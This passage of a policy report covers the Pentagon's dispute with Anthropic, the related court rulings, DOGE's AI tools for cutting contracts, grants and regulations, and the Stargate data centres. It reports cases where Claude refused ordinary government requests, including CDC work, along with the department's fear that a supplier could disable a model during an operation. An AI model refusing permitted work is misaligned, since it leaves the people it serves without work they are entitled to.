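The government's greatest leverage over Anthropic therefore came from its power to frighten off other buyers rather than from its own spending. Much of that power had no legal basis. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic.

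### OpenAI's terms

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. The company accepted the department's principle of lawful use but added safeguards, some of which resemble those Anthropic had wanted.

| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if the law allows it | No deliberate surveillance of people in the United States, under a clause added on 2 March |
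| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | In approved government environments, including contractors' | In the cloud only, not on drones or other field equipment |
| Technical control in use | None over a deployed model | OpenAI's own safety software |
| If the two sides fall out | Help with moving to another supplier | OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks its terms |

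The main difference is who decides what the limits mean. OpenAI's weapons term depends on existing law and department policy, and the department can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic's prohibitions would have applied whatever the law or policy allowed, unless the company agreed to an exception. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them "in real time" to ask for one. A commander could hardly accept that during an operation. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

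OpenAI's surveillance clause is closer to Anthropic's demand, but the word "deliberate" is open to dispute. If an analyst asked a model to find patterns in location records gathered for a foreign investigation, and the records included thousands of Americans, the department could argue that any surveillance of them was incidental. Anthropic's ban is also unclear about how many people must be surveilled for it to count as "mass" surveillance. OpenAI's agreement also doesn't cover intelligence agencies such as the NSA, where limits on surveillance matter most.

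OpenAI's safety software could refuse a request that openly asks for something forbidden, such as a list of people who attended a protest. It would have more trouble with requests that look ordinary, because it receives the text and perhaps some context but may be unable to tell whether the data came from a lawful source or what an official will do with the answer. Running models only in the cloud keeps them off drones, but another system could still use a model's answer to choose a target. OpenAI staff with security clearances might notice such uses if the department lets them see enough of the work.

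Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was criticising a rival that had just taken his company's place, and the software could still catch some clear violations. The software also gives OpenAI more technical power to interrupt the military's work than Anthropic had. Michael's risk memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, yet the department made an agreement with OpenAI, which could block requests as they came in. The government evidently worried less about a supplier's technical control than about whether it trusted the supplier to follow the government's view of what was allowed.

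Tillipman calls this way of setting rules "regulation by contract" and considers it a poor substitute for legislation. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and the public may never see the full text. Its protections can also end when the customer changes supplier, as Anthropic's two prohibitions did. Congress could set limits that apply to every model the military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) described the dispute for lawmakers in April.

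### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and each led to a different court. On 9 March Anthropic challenged both designations.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on the military's sensitive systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
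| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

#### The California ruling

On 26 March, Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. The final ruling in August went against the government on almost every claim.

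Lin first held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Congress had written section 3252 to address covert sabotage by hostile actors, and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. By the time of the ruling, the government had accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also changed its explanation. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of hidden changes in a future update. Lin noted that the department tested each update and decided when to install it.

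The department had also skipped required steps. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of any. Department rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided the assessment instead. Lin found that the government violated Anthropic's constitutional right to due process by acting without first giving the company a chance to respond.

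Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. The government had accepted the usage restrictions for two years and first raised a possible designation after the dispute became public. Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier by ordinary means.

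#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court had been cautious in April, when it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the order, in which the judges attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept the department's contract terms. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war.

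In September, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

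The government's evidence on those incidents is weaker than that summary suggests. Lin's order describes a 2025 case in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but the company took no action to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection. These facts leave some uncertainty about how a model will behave, but they give little reason to treat Anthropic as unusually risky.

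The legal outcome depended on the meaning of the verbs "manipulate" and "deny". The majority took the first to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and the second to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive, so the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

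Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception, not suppliers that state their terms openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

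Henderson's warning is about the main weakness of the majority's approach. Many software licences limit what customers may do, and some products enforce those limits automatically. If declining to allow a use counts as "denying" it, the definition covers much ordinary software. An agency head must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would work, but judges tend to defer to such findings. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's words described different threats.

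#### Where the courts disagree

The two readings of the statutes can both be right, because only section 3252 requires an "adversary" and "subvert" implies hostility more clearly than "manipulate" does. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile because they concern the same events.

On speech, the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety since its founding, and the department still awarded it the $200 million agreement in July 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when he refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, in which Katsas treated Hegseth's remarks about "virtue-signaling" as rhetoric around a contract dispute. Lin had noted that Amodei's refusal in that final week was also a public criticism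 of the government, and that the government punished the company a day later.

The timeline is good evidence that general advocacy for AI safety did not cause the break. It can't separate the effect of the refusal from that of the publicity around it, because both reached a crisis at the same time. But Michael's memorandum lists them separately and describes the publicity as making the risk worse. That favours Lin's view that speech contributed, although the department might have dropped Anthropic over the refusal alone.

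The courts also differed on due process. The D.C. Circuit held that the department gave Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards, a sequence section 4713 permits when there is an urgent security interest. Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief that it did not receive the written determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. Lin had found no urgency that would justify acting before Anthropic could contest the decision. The department's willingness to keep using Claude for six months supports that finding.

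Both cases may continue. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case there, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a page in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights litigation, still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

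### Claude's return to civilian agencies

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on 27 February, the day GSA removed it from USAi. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week. Homeland Security officials ordered firewall blocks, and Veterans Affairs suspended access pending further guidance.

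The speed suggests that most of these agencies depended little on Claude for everyday work, although they may have lost specialised tools, as the FDA did. It also shows how much a supplier's civilian business can depend on one presidential decision. Anthropic told the court that government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage restrictions.

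Lin's order of 26 March lifted the ban for civilian agencies, and by April Claude was back on USAi. The section 4713 designation still barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, including as a subcontractor, but other agencies were free to buy from the company. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss Mythos. According to news reports at about that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services a few weeks earlier, but had reportedly begun to deploy Mythos.

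Weekly users of Claude for Government grew eightfold between February and October despite the ban. The $1 price probably explains much of the growth, but the growth is still evidence against the idea that the Pentagon's designation persuaded civilian officials that Claude was dangerous.

### A veto or a punishment

Supporters of the government's action say Anthropic, a supplier, tried to dictate military policy. They argue that Amodei, unlike elected leaders and the officials they appoint, does not answer to the public for how the country fights. His company's limits went beyond the law, and because Claude was the only model on the military's classified networks, they applied wherever the military wanted to use a frontier model for classified work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical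 supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the department.

Anthropic did not claim authority over military decisions. Amodei wrote that these belong to the department, not private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. Suppliers often decline work they think is unsafe, but a refusal matters more when the customer has no alternative, and the Pentagon had let itself end up without one.

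The opposing view is that the government punished Anthropic for its opinions. The main argument for this is that the government went much further than it needed to. It could have ended its contracts and moved to another supplier, with Anthropic's help. Instead, the President banned Claude from agencies with no military role, and Hegseth tried to stop private companies from dealing with Anthropic even on unrelated business. A day after the formal designation, Michael sent a message that a deal was "very close", which is also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. CCIA and other trade groups backed Anthropic in court, as did some OpenAI and Google employees in a personal capacity.

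The government's best answer is that ending its own contracts would not have been enough. Much of the military's access to Claude came through other companies' products, so Anthropic could have remained a subcontractor after the department stopped buying from it directly. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors. The department could also have told Palantir and other contractors which models it would accept in their products. That would have been slower than a single designation but would have targeted the systems at issue.

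The department had good reason not to let one company's terms govern its only classified model, and it was entitled to look for other suppliers. This doesn't explain the wider ban, which even the government's lawyers did not fully defend. Anthropic held the strongest position any frontier AI company had reached inside the military, but it didn't have enough influence to get the department to keep two restrictions that had been in force for two years.

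## AI tools in the federal efficiency drive

President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order in January 2025 to cut federal spending. It was a unit of the Executive Office of the President and placed small teams inside other agencies. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, led the effort until May 2025. Williams (2026) reported in *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* that DOGE had in practice shut down by the end of 2025. Its temporary organisation formally expired on 4 July 2026. DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, against an original goal of $2 trillion. Mion (2026) noted in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* that DOGE's published receipts did not fully document the claimed savings.

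DOGE turned to AI partly because its deadlines were short. On 26 February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants with their DOGE teams. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system, had 76,000 contracts by its own count, so it would have had to review more than 2,500 a day.

### Contract review at Veterans Affairs

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, started at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on 17 March 2025 and finished the first version of a contract review tool the next day. The tool labelled contracts "MUNCHABLE" if it classified them as expendable. ProPublica obtained the code and showed it to half a dozen AI and procurement experts, who all found it flawed.

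The tool gave an OpenAI model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model first extracted basic facts, such as the contract's number and value, then decided in a second pass whether the contract was munchable. Its instructions were to spare "direct patient care" and flag work that VA staff could do themselves, but they did not include how the VA operates or which contracts the law requires.

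The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct values were in a public database. It flagged internet service for VA offices because the service was not patient care. It also labeled a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, "munchable" even though it could not find any details about the contract. ProPublica also found that Lavingia had added corrections to the prompt only for contracts the tool had failed to flag, not for those it had wrongly flagged.

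Lavingia said he gave the list to VA employees, who corrected the wrong values, and that nobody ended a contract "without human review". VA described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff. Some employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, managers had told staff to defend threatened contracts in 255 characters or fewer.

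The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and VA said it had cancelled nearly 600. Even if all of those came from the tool's list, officials had not acted on about 70% of its recommendations. ProPublica could match only about two dozen cancellations to the list, including a contract for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. VA had not published a full list of cancellations, so the overlap may be larger, and a match doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellation. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that VA's secrecy left no confidence that it had properly checked whether the contracts were wasteful.

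### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research and public history projects, human review failed almost completely. In April 2025, DOGE terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. The most detailed account is in federal judge McMahon's (2026) ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

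NEH staff had already rated grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the President had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, one of two DOGE employees assigned to the agency, looked for more grants to cut among those staff had rated unrelated. He pasted short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT, asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications.

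ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, and for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. It also said yes to a project to digitise a medical library's books with movable flaps, because the work promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

Fox combined these answers with the staff ratings and sent the list to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, without telling him that ChatGPT had written the explanations. McDonald objected to cancelling grants where the explanation showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him, and DOGE sent the termination notices under his name. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained in place.

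In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that she permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. The order covers all affected grantees, according to the Authors Guild, a plaintiff. McMahon held the officials responsible for what the software produced, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*.

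DOGE could easily have done this work without ChatGPT. Fox had begun by searching for terms such as "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants". One person spending two minutes on each of the roughly 1,160 descriptions in his ChatGPT spreadsheet could have read them all in about 39 hours. An NEH official testified that DOGE came to target any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities, so many of these grants would probably have lost their funding whatever ChatGPT answered.

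### SweetREX

DOGE developed an AI tool called SweetREX to help cut federal regulations by half. It was named after Christopher Sweet, whom DOGE recruited while he was an undergraduate at the University of Chicago. In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained a presentation describing the plan. According to PYMNTS's summary, *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory ‘Delete’ List*, the tool would analyse about 200,000 federal rules and identify some 100,000 to eliminate by January 2026, the first anniversary of the President's inauguration.

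The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) later released its SweetREX documents to Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group. The Lever, a news outlet, first reported on them in April 2026, in an article that also appeared as Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation*. The instructions and slides in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) set out the process:

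1. For each section of a regulation, the software collects the statutes that the regulation cites as its legal basis.
2. A language model decides whether those statutes require the section, and enters YES or NO in a spreadsheet with its reasons. It also picks out clauses to delete from sections that it would otherwise keep.
3. The staff who run the programme agree or disagree with each answer, or exclude the section, for example because another rule change already covers it. Lawyers then review their choices.
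4. The software uses the completed spreadsheet to draft the documents for a repeal. These can be a proposed rule, which invites public comment, or a direct final rule, a faster route for changes that officials expect to be uncontroversial.
5. If the public comments, the software groups the comments by argument and drafts a final rule using the arguments that staff select.

It is often difficult to decide what a statute requires. Suppose a law orders HUD to inspect subsidised flats every year, and HUD's regulation adds that inspectors must test the smoke alarms. The law does not mention smoke alarms, so a literal reader would say it does not require the test. But Congress may have left HUD to decide what an inspection should include, and without rules like this one the annual inspection could mean very little.

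SweetREX's criteria also went beyond what the law requires. HUD's guide lists nine, drawn from an executive order and from *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Some of the criteria concern legal authority, but others concern whether a rule's costs appear to outweigh its benefits, or whether it impedes innovation or burdens small businesses. Those are policy judgements, and the guide describes giving the model statutes, not economic evidence. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee said it was "infeasible" for a language model to reach reasoned judgements about *Loper Bright*.

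In principle, SweetREX had a much stronger human check than the humanities review, because HUD's staff and lawyers made every decision. However, the guide for reviewers described deletion as "the default case". An employee who wanted to keep a section that the tool had marked for deletion had to write three or four sentences explaining why it was essential, but needed only one sentence to delete a section that the tool would have kept. A reviewer with hundreds of rows to get through would have had a reason to accept the deletions.

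According to one slide, SweetREX would cut the work on each section from 30 hours to 1.2. If each of the 100,000 rules were a single section, repealing them all would take about 1,500 people a full year by the old method and about 60 with the tool. DOGE's target was realistic only if the tool worked nearly as well as advertised. The former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions about the time needed to review public comments "wildly incorrect", because that step alone often took weeks.

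#### What HUD repealed

According to the July 2025 presentation, HUD had used the tool to make "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" in under two weeks, and the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Three HUD employees confirmed that the department had recently used the tool, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. A staff member at an agency that tested the tool said it had made several errors, The Daily Beast reported.

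The Daily Beast also wrote that DOGE had "deleted" more than a thousand regulations, but these were decisions in a spreadsheet, and to repeal the regulations HUD would still have to publish a rule change, in most cases after inviting comments on it. A person familiar with the records request told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, showed whether HUD had rescinded any rules because of SweetREX. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool.

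WIRED reported in July 2026 that HUD had withheld more than 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI, for reasons such as "draft of AI prompt". *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), a list of news reports compiled by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of the administration, includes the WIRED report. HUD may have repealed some rules that SweetREX flagged, but nobody outside the government has been able to identify one. DOGE wound down before the January 2026 deadline, and there is no sign that the government repealed anywhere near 100,000 rules.

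### Chatbots and staff emails

The DOGE period also brought simpler tools. In spring 2025, while GSA was laying off many of its employees, it gave those who remained a general-purpose chatbot, whose answers they had to judge for themselves. The Revolving Door Project describes the chatbot as a replacement for their dismissed colleagues, which probably overstates what it could do in an agency that manages buildings and negotiates contracts. Once USAi launched that August, GSA did not have to rely on a single developer.

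WIRED reported, based on materials it had reviewed, that DOGE staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, tested and used Meta's Llama 2 to sort replies to the "Fork in the Road" email, which had invited federal workers to resign. Llama 2 was nearly two years old by then, and Meta had already released much better models.

### Staff losses and dependence on AI

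In August 2025, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, answered "100%" when asked whether the administration planned to use AI to make up for lost staff. More than 148,000 civil servants had left since President Trump took office, according to the Revolving Door Project's summary of the interview.

Losing staff can make an agency depend on AI without making it depend on a particular company. In a hypothetical office, ten people process 1,000 applications a week. The agency dismisses six of them and gives the other four an AI tool that lets them process the same number. If the tool disappears, the four can process only 400, and the backlog grows by 600 a week. A rival's model might fix this within days, while hiring and training six people would take months. But if the six who left were the ones who could judge the office's decisions, it may be unable to test the rival's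 model properly, which would give it a reason to stay with its current supplier.

The 148,000 departures cover every occupation, so they don't show how many people with the skills to check AI tools have left. Figures from VA are more useful because they cover contracting officials, who would notice an error such as valuing a $35,000 contract at $34 million. VA's purchasing offices had lost an average of 15% of these officials by November 2025, and the office that handles veterans' benefits had lost 20%, according to a GAO report covered by U.S. Medicine.

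At a conference in October 2026, an Agriculture Department official linked cuts to weaker checking of AI. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead, said that keeping a person involved in every AI task was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that Rojas wanted to let AI agents work alone only with minimal access and constant monitoring. But an adviser at Customs and Border Protection supported keeping people involved, and an official from the nuclear security agency said it limited staff to specific models whose output it could trust.

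AI does not yet seem to save enough time to replace the people who left. At the same event, a State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saved its users about two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week. If an office loses 15% of its staff, each remaining employee has to do nearly 18% more work. The comparison is rough, because AI saves far more time on some tasks than on others, but it suggests that Barbaccia's plan would leave a large gap. An agency could not fill that gap just by switching to another company's chatbot.

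Inspectors general found weak oversight of AI at several agencies in 2026:

- VA gave clinical staff generative AI chat tools without proper safeguards, which created "risks for patient safety", as FedScoop reported.
- The Small Business Administration had no AI governance board and no strategy for generative AI, according to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.
- The Internal Revenue Service kept inconsistent records of how it checked the data behind its high-impact AI, which Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, described.

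These findings fit the idea that agencies adopted AI faster than they could supervise it. Staff cuts are only one possible cause. VA's inspector general also pointed to the administration's push to reduce oversight, and federal agencies had trouble managing new technology long before 2025.

The government has begun to rebuild some of its expertise. In December 2025 it launched the US Tech Force, a two-year programme to place 1,000 technologists in agencies. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI agreed to help with job fairs, talks and mentoring. The recruits could help agencies test rival products, though their mentors may come from companies that sell those products.

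### What the AI companies did

Officials, not AI companies, designed most of these tools. The table shows how little the developers needed to do.

| Use | Model | How officials got it |
|---|---|---|
| VA contract review | Older OpenAI models | VA already had a contract |
| Humanities grants | ChatGPT | DOGE staff used it five months before OpenAI's $1 offer |
| Replies to the resignation email | Meta's Llama 2 | Anyone can download it |
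| SweetREX | Named in HUD's slides only as "the LLM" | Unclear |
| Homeland Security data | A customised version of Grok | DOGE reportedly brought it in |

These cases are poor evidence that suppliers influenced policy. Lavingia and Fox wrote their own prompts, and officials decided what to cancel. OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from the loss of a humanities grant, and either man could have used another company's model with little extra work. The cases do show that existing suppliers had a small advantage. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because it was the one VA had under contract, even though newer OpenAI models could have read far more of each document.

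Companies play a larger part when they supply the whole tool. At the health department, Palantir's software has screened grants and job descriptions for DEI and "gender ideology", according to a February 2026 WIRED report listed by the Revolving Door Project. One of the offices that used it, the Administration for Children and Families, had lost 40% of its workforce by April 2025. That office would probably have more trouble replacing Palantir than Fox would have had replacing ChatGPT, because Palantir's product was part of its routine work and it had fewer people to take over. But the screening carried out the President's orders, and nothing suggests that Palantir chose the criteria.

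### Musk's two roles

Musk is the exception, because he led DOGE while owning a company that wanted to sell AI to the government. In May 2025 the Australian Financial Review reported that DOGE had used a customised version of Grok to analyse data at the Department of Homeland Security without the department's approval. According to the Revolving Door Project's summary, this may have broken security and privacy laws.

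The report raised ethical concerns that Musk could have used his position to steer agencies towards his own product, and that xAI could have gained access to government data that its rivals did not have. A federal criminal law bars officials, including temporary ones like Musk, from taking part personally and substantially in a government matter that affects their finances. Whether Musk broke this law would depend on his role in the decision to use Grok, which is not publicly known.

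The White House had said in February 2025 that Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict of interest, which left him to judge his own conflicts. Homeland Security denied that DOGE had pushed its employees to use any particular product, but that did not settle whether DOGE's own staff had used Grok on the department's data.

DOGE's other projects are better evidence in Musk's favour. While he was in charge, its staff used OpenAI's models at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the National Endowment for the Humanities, and Meta's at the Office of Personnel Management. If Musk had wanted DOGE to promote Grok everywhere, it could easily have started at those agencies.

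xAI's main government deals, its Pentagon agreement in July 2025 and its OneGov offer in September, came after Musk had left and had similar terms to its rivals' deals. The matching terms suggest that xAI did not get a better price or a larger contract because of Musk. They don't show whether it would have been on the list without him. Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks the same month as the Pentagon agreement, and a less well-connected company might have had to wait after such an episode. On the other hand, the Pentagon wanted several suppliers, and few American companies had models as capable as xAI's.

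If Musk gained an advantage for xAI, it came from his government position and his closeness to the President. Homeland Security had no reported dependence on Grok in May 2025, so xAI would not have been using switching costs as leverage.

The available audits do not establish whether xAI obtained government data. GAO's *DOGE*, based on an 18-month review that ended in September 2026, covered six agencies but not Homeland Security. DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the six agencies. Some of these systems held personal information, but GAO could not determine whether team members could view or change it. VA and the Small Business Administration did not respond to GAO's questions about access. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that three other agencies withheld answers, citing lawsuits or the nature of the information.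 GAO rejected those reasons, saying it had routinely obtained the same kind of information from agencies in the past.

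## Stargate and other public-private computing projects

The government has mostly helped AI companies build data centres rather than acting as their customer. The best-known case is Stargate, a private programme to build data centres for OpenAI. President Trump presented it at the White House on 21 January 2025, alongside the heads of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years", starting with $100 billion immediately.

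The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The US government was not an investor. The partners also committed to a target of 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, according to OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle*. For comparison, New York City's peak electricity demand is about 11 GW.

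### Announced, signed and built

The joint venture made little progress as a company. According to Chen's *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*, The Information reported in early 2026 that the venture had no dedicated team and no facilities under development because the partners disagreed over leadership and financial responsibility. OpenAI went ahead through separate deals with Oracle, SoftBank and other builders. Stargate had by then become "a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026).

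| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $500 billion and 10 GW, by 2029 | January 2025 |
| Signed contracts | More than 10 GW | April 2026 |
| Delivered to OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, according to Oracle | 618 megawatts (MW) | 10 September 2026 |
| Estimated to be operating in Abilene | 824 MW, at a cost of $31.2 billion | 1 November 2026 |

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) said the company had passed its 10 GW goal and was "ahead of schedule". The company was ahead on contracts, which take much less time than construction.

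The November estimate comes from *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres using satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. The 824 MW figure counts only the computing equipment, while the whole site, including cooling, needs about 1.2 GW. Abilene therefore provides 8% to 12% of the 10 GW target, depending on which measure the target uses, and accounts for about 6% of the $500 billion. By November, 44% of the four years had passed.

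These percentages make Stargate look further behind than it is, because most of the other sites were due to open near the end of the period. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* found work under way at seven US sites with more than 9 GW of planned capacity, though only Abilene was running. It projected that five would be complete in late 2028. The second Texas site, in Shackelford County, had no computing power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. The New Mexico site was still under construction in September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

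Even estimates of operating capacity can be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI first estimated Abilene's April capacity at 0.6 GW. According to its *Changelog*, it cut the estimate to about 0.3 GW within days, after Oracle indicated that only 200 MW of computing was operational.

In March 2026, OpenAI also dropped its plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW. The Decoder reported that the extra power would not have arrived for at least a year, and that OpenAI preferred to put Nvidia's next generation of chips in another data centre. Power and cooling faults had shut the existing site for days at a time during its first winter, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Microsoft took over the 900 MW that OpenAI gave up.

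OpenAI has since added far more planned capacity than it dropped, including a Georgia project with contracts for 3.2 GW of power and an Ohio site with about 8 GW of computing. But it needs capacity sooner than the large sites can provide. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 MW, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026).

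### What the government supplies

Federal agencies have not paid for Stargate's data centres, but they have made them easier to build and equip. Most of this help is open to any large developer:

- **Permits.** In July 2025 President Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order telling agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits for large data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them.
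- **Land.** The same order told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make suitable federal land available. The Energy Department had already published a list of 16 possible sites, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*.
- **Energy.** On his first day in office, President Trump signed *Declaring a National Energy Emergency*, which told agencies to use emergency powers to approve energy projects. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the federal energy regulator to consider rules for connecting large power users to the grid faster.
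- **Tariffs.** In April 2025 President Trump exempted servers and chips from his "reciprocal" tariffs. A January 2026 proclamation put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips but exempted those for US data centres.
- **Export licences.** In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Abu Dhabi company G42, which is building Stargate's site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips.
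- **Diplomacy.** *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, another executive order from July 2025, told officials to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. President Trump's trade deal with Japan is also helping to provide power for the Ohio site.

Much of this help, such as the environmental review, is also available to developers that sell nothing to federal agencies, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI gained anything from being a government supplier.

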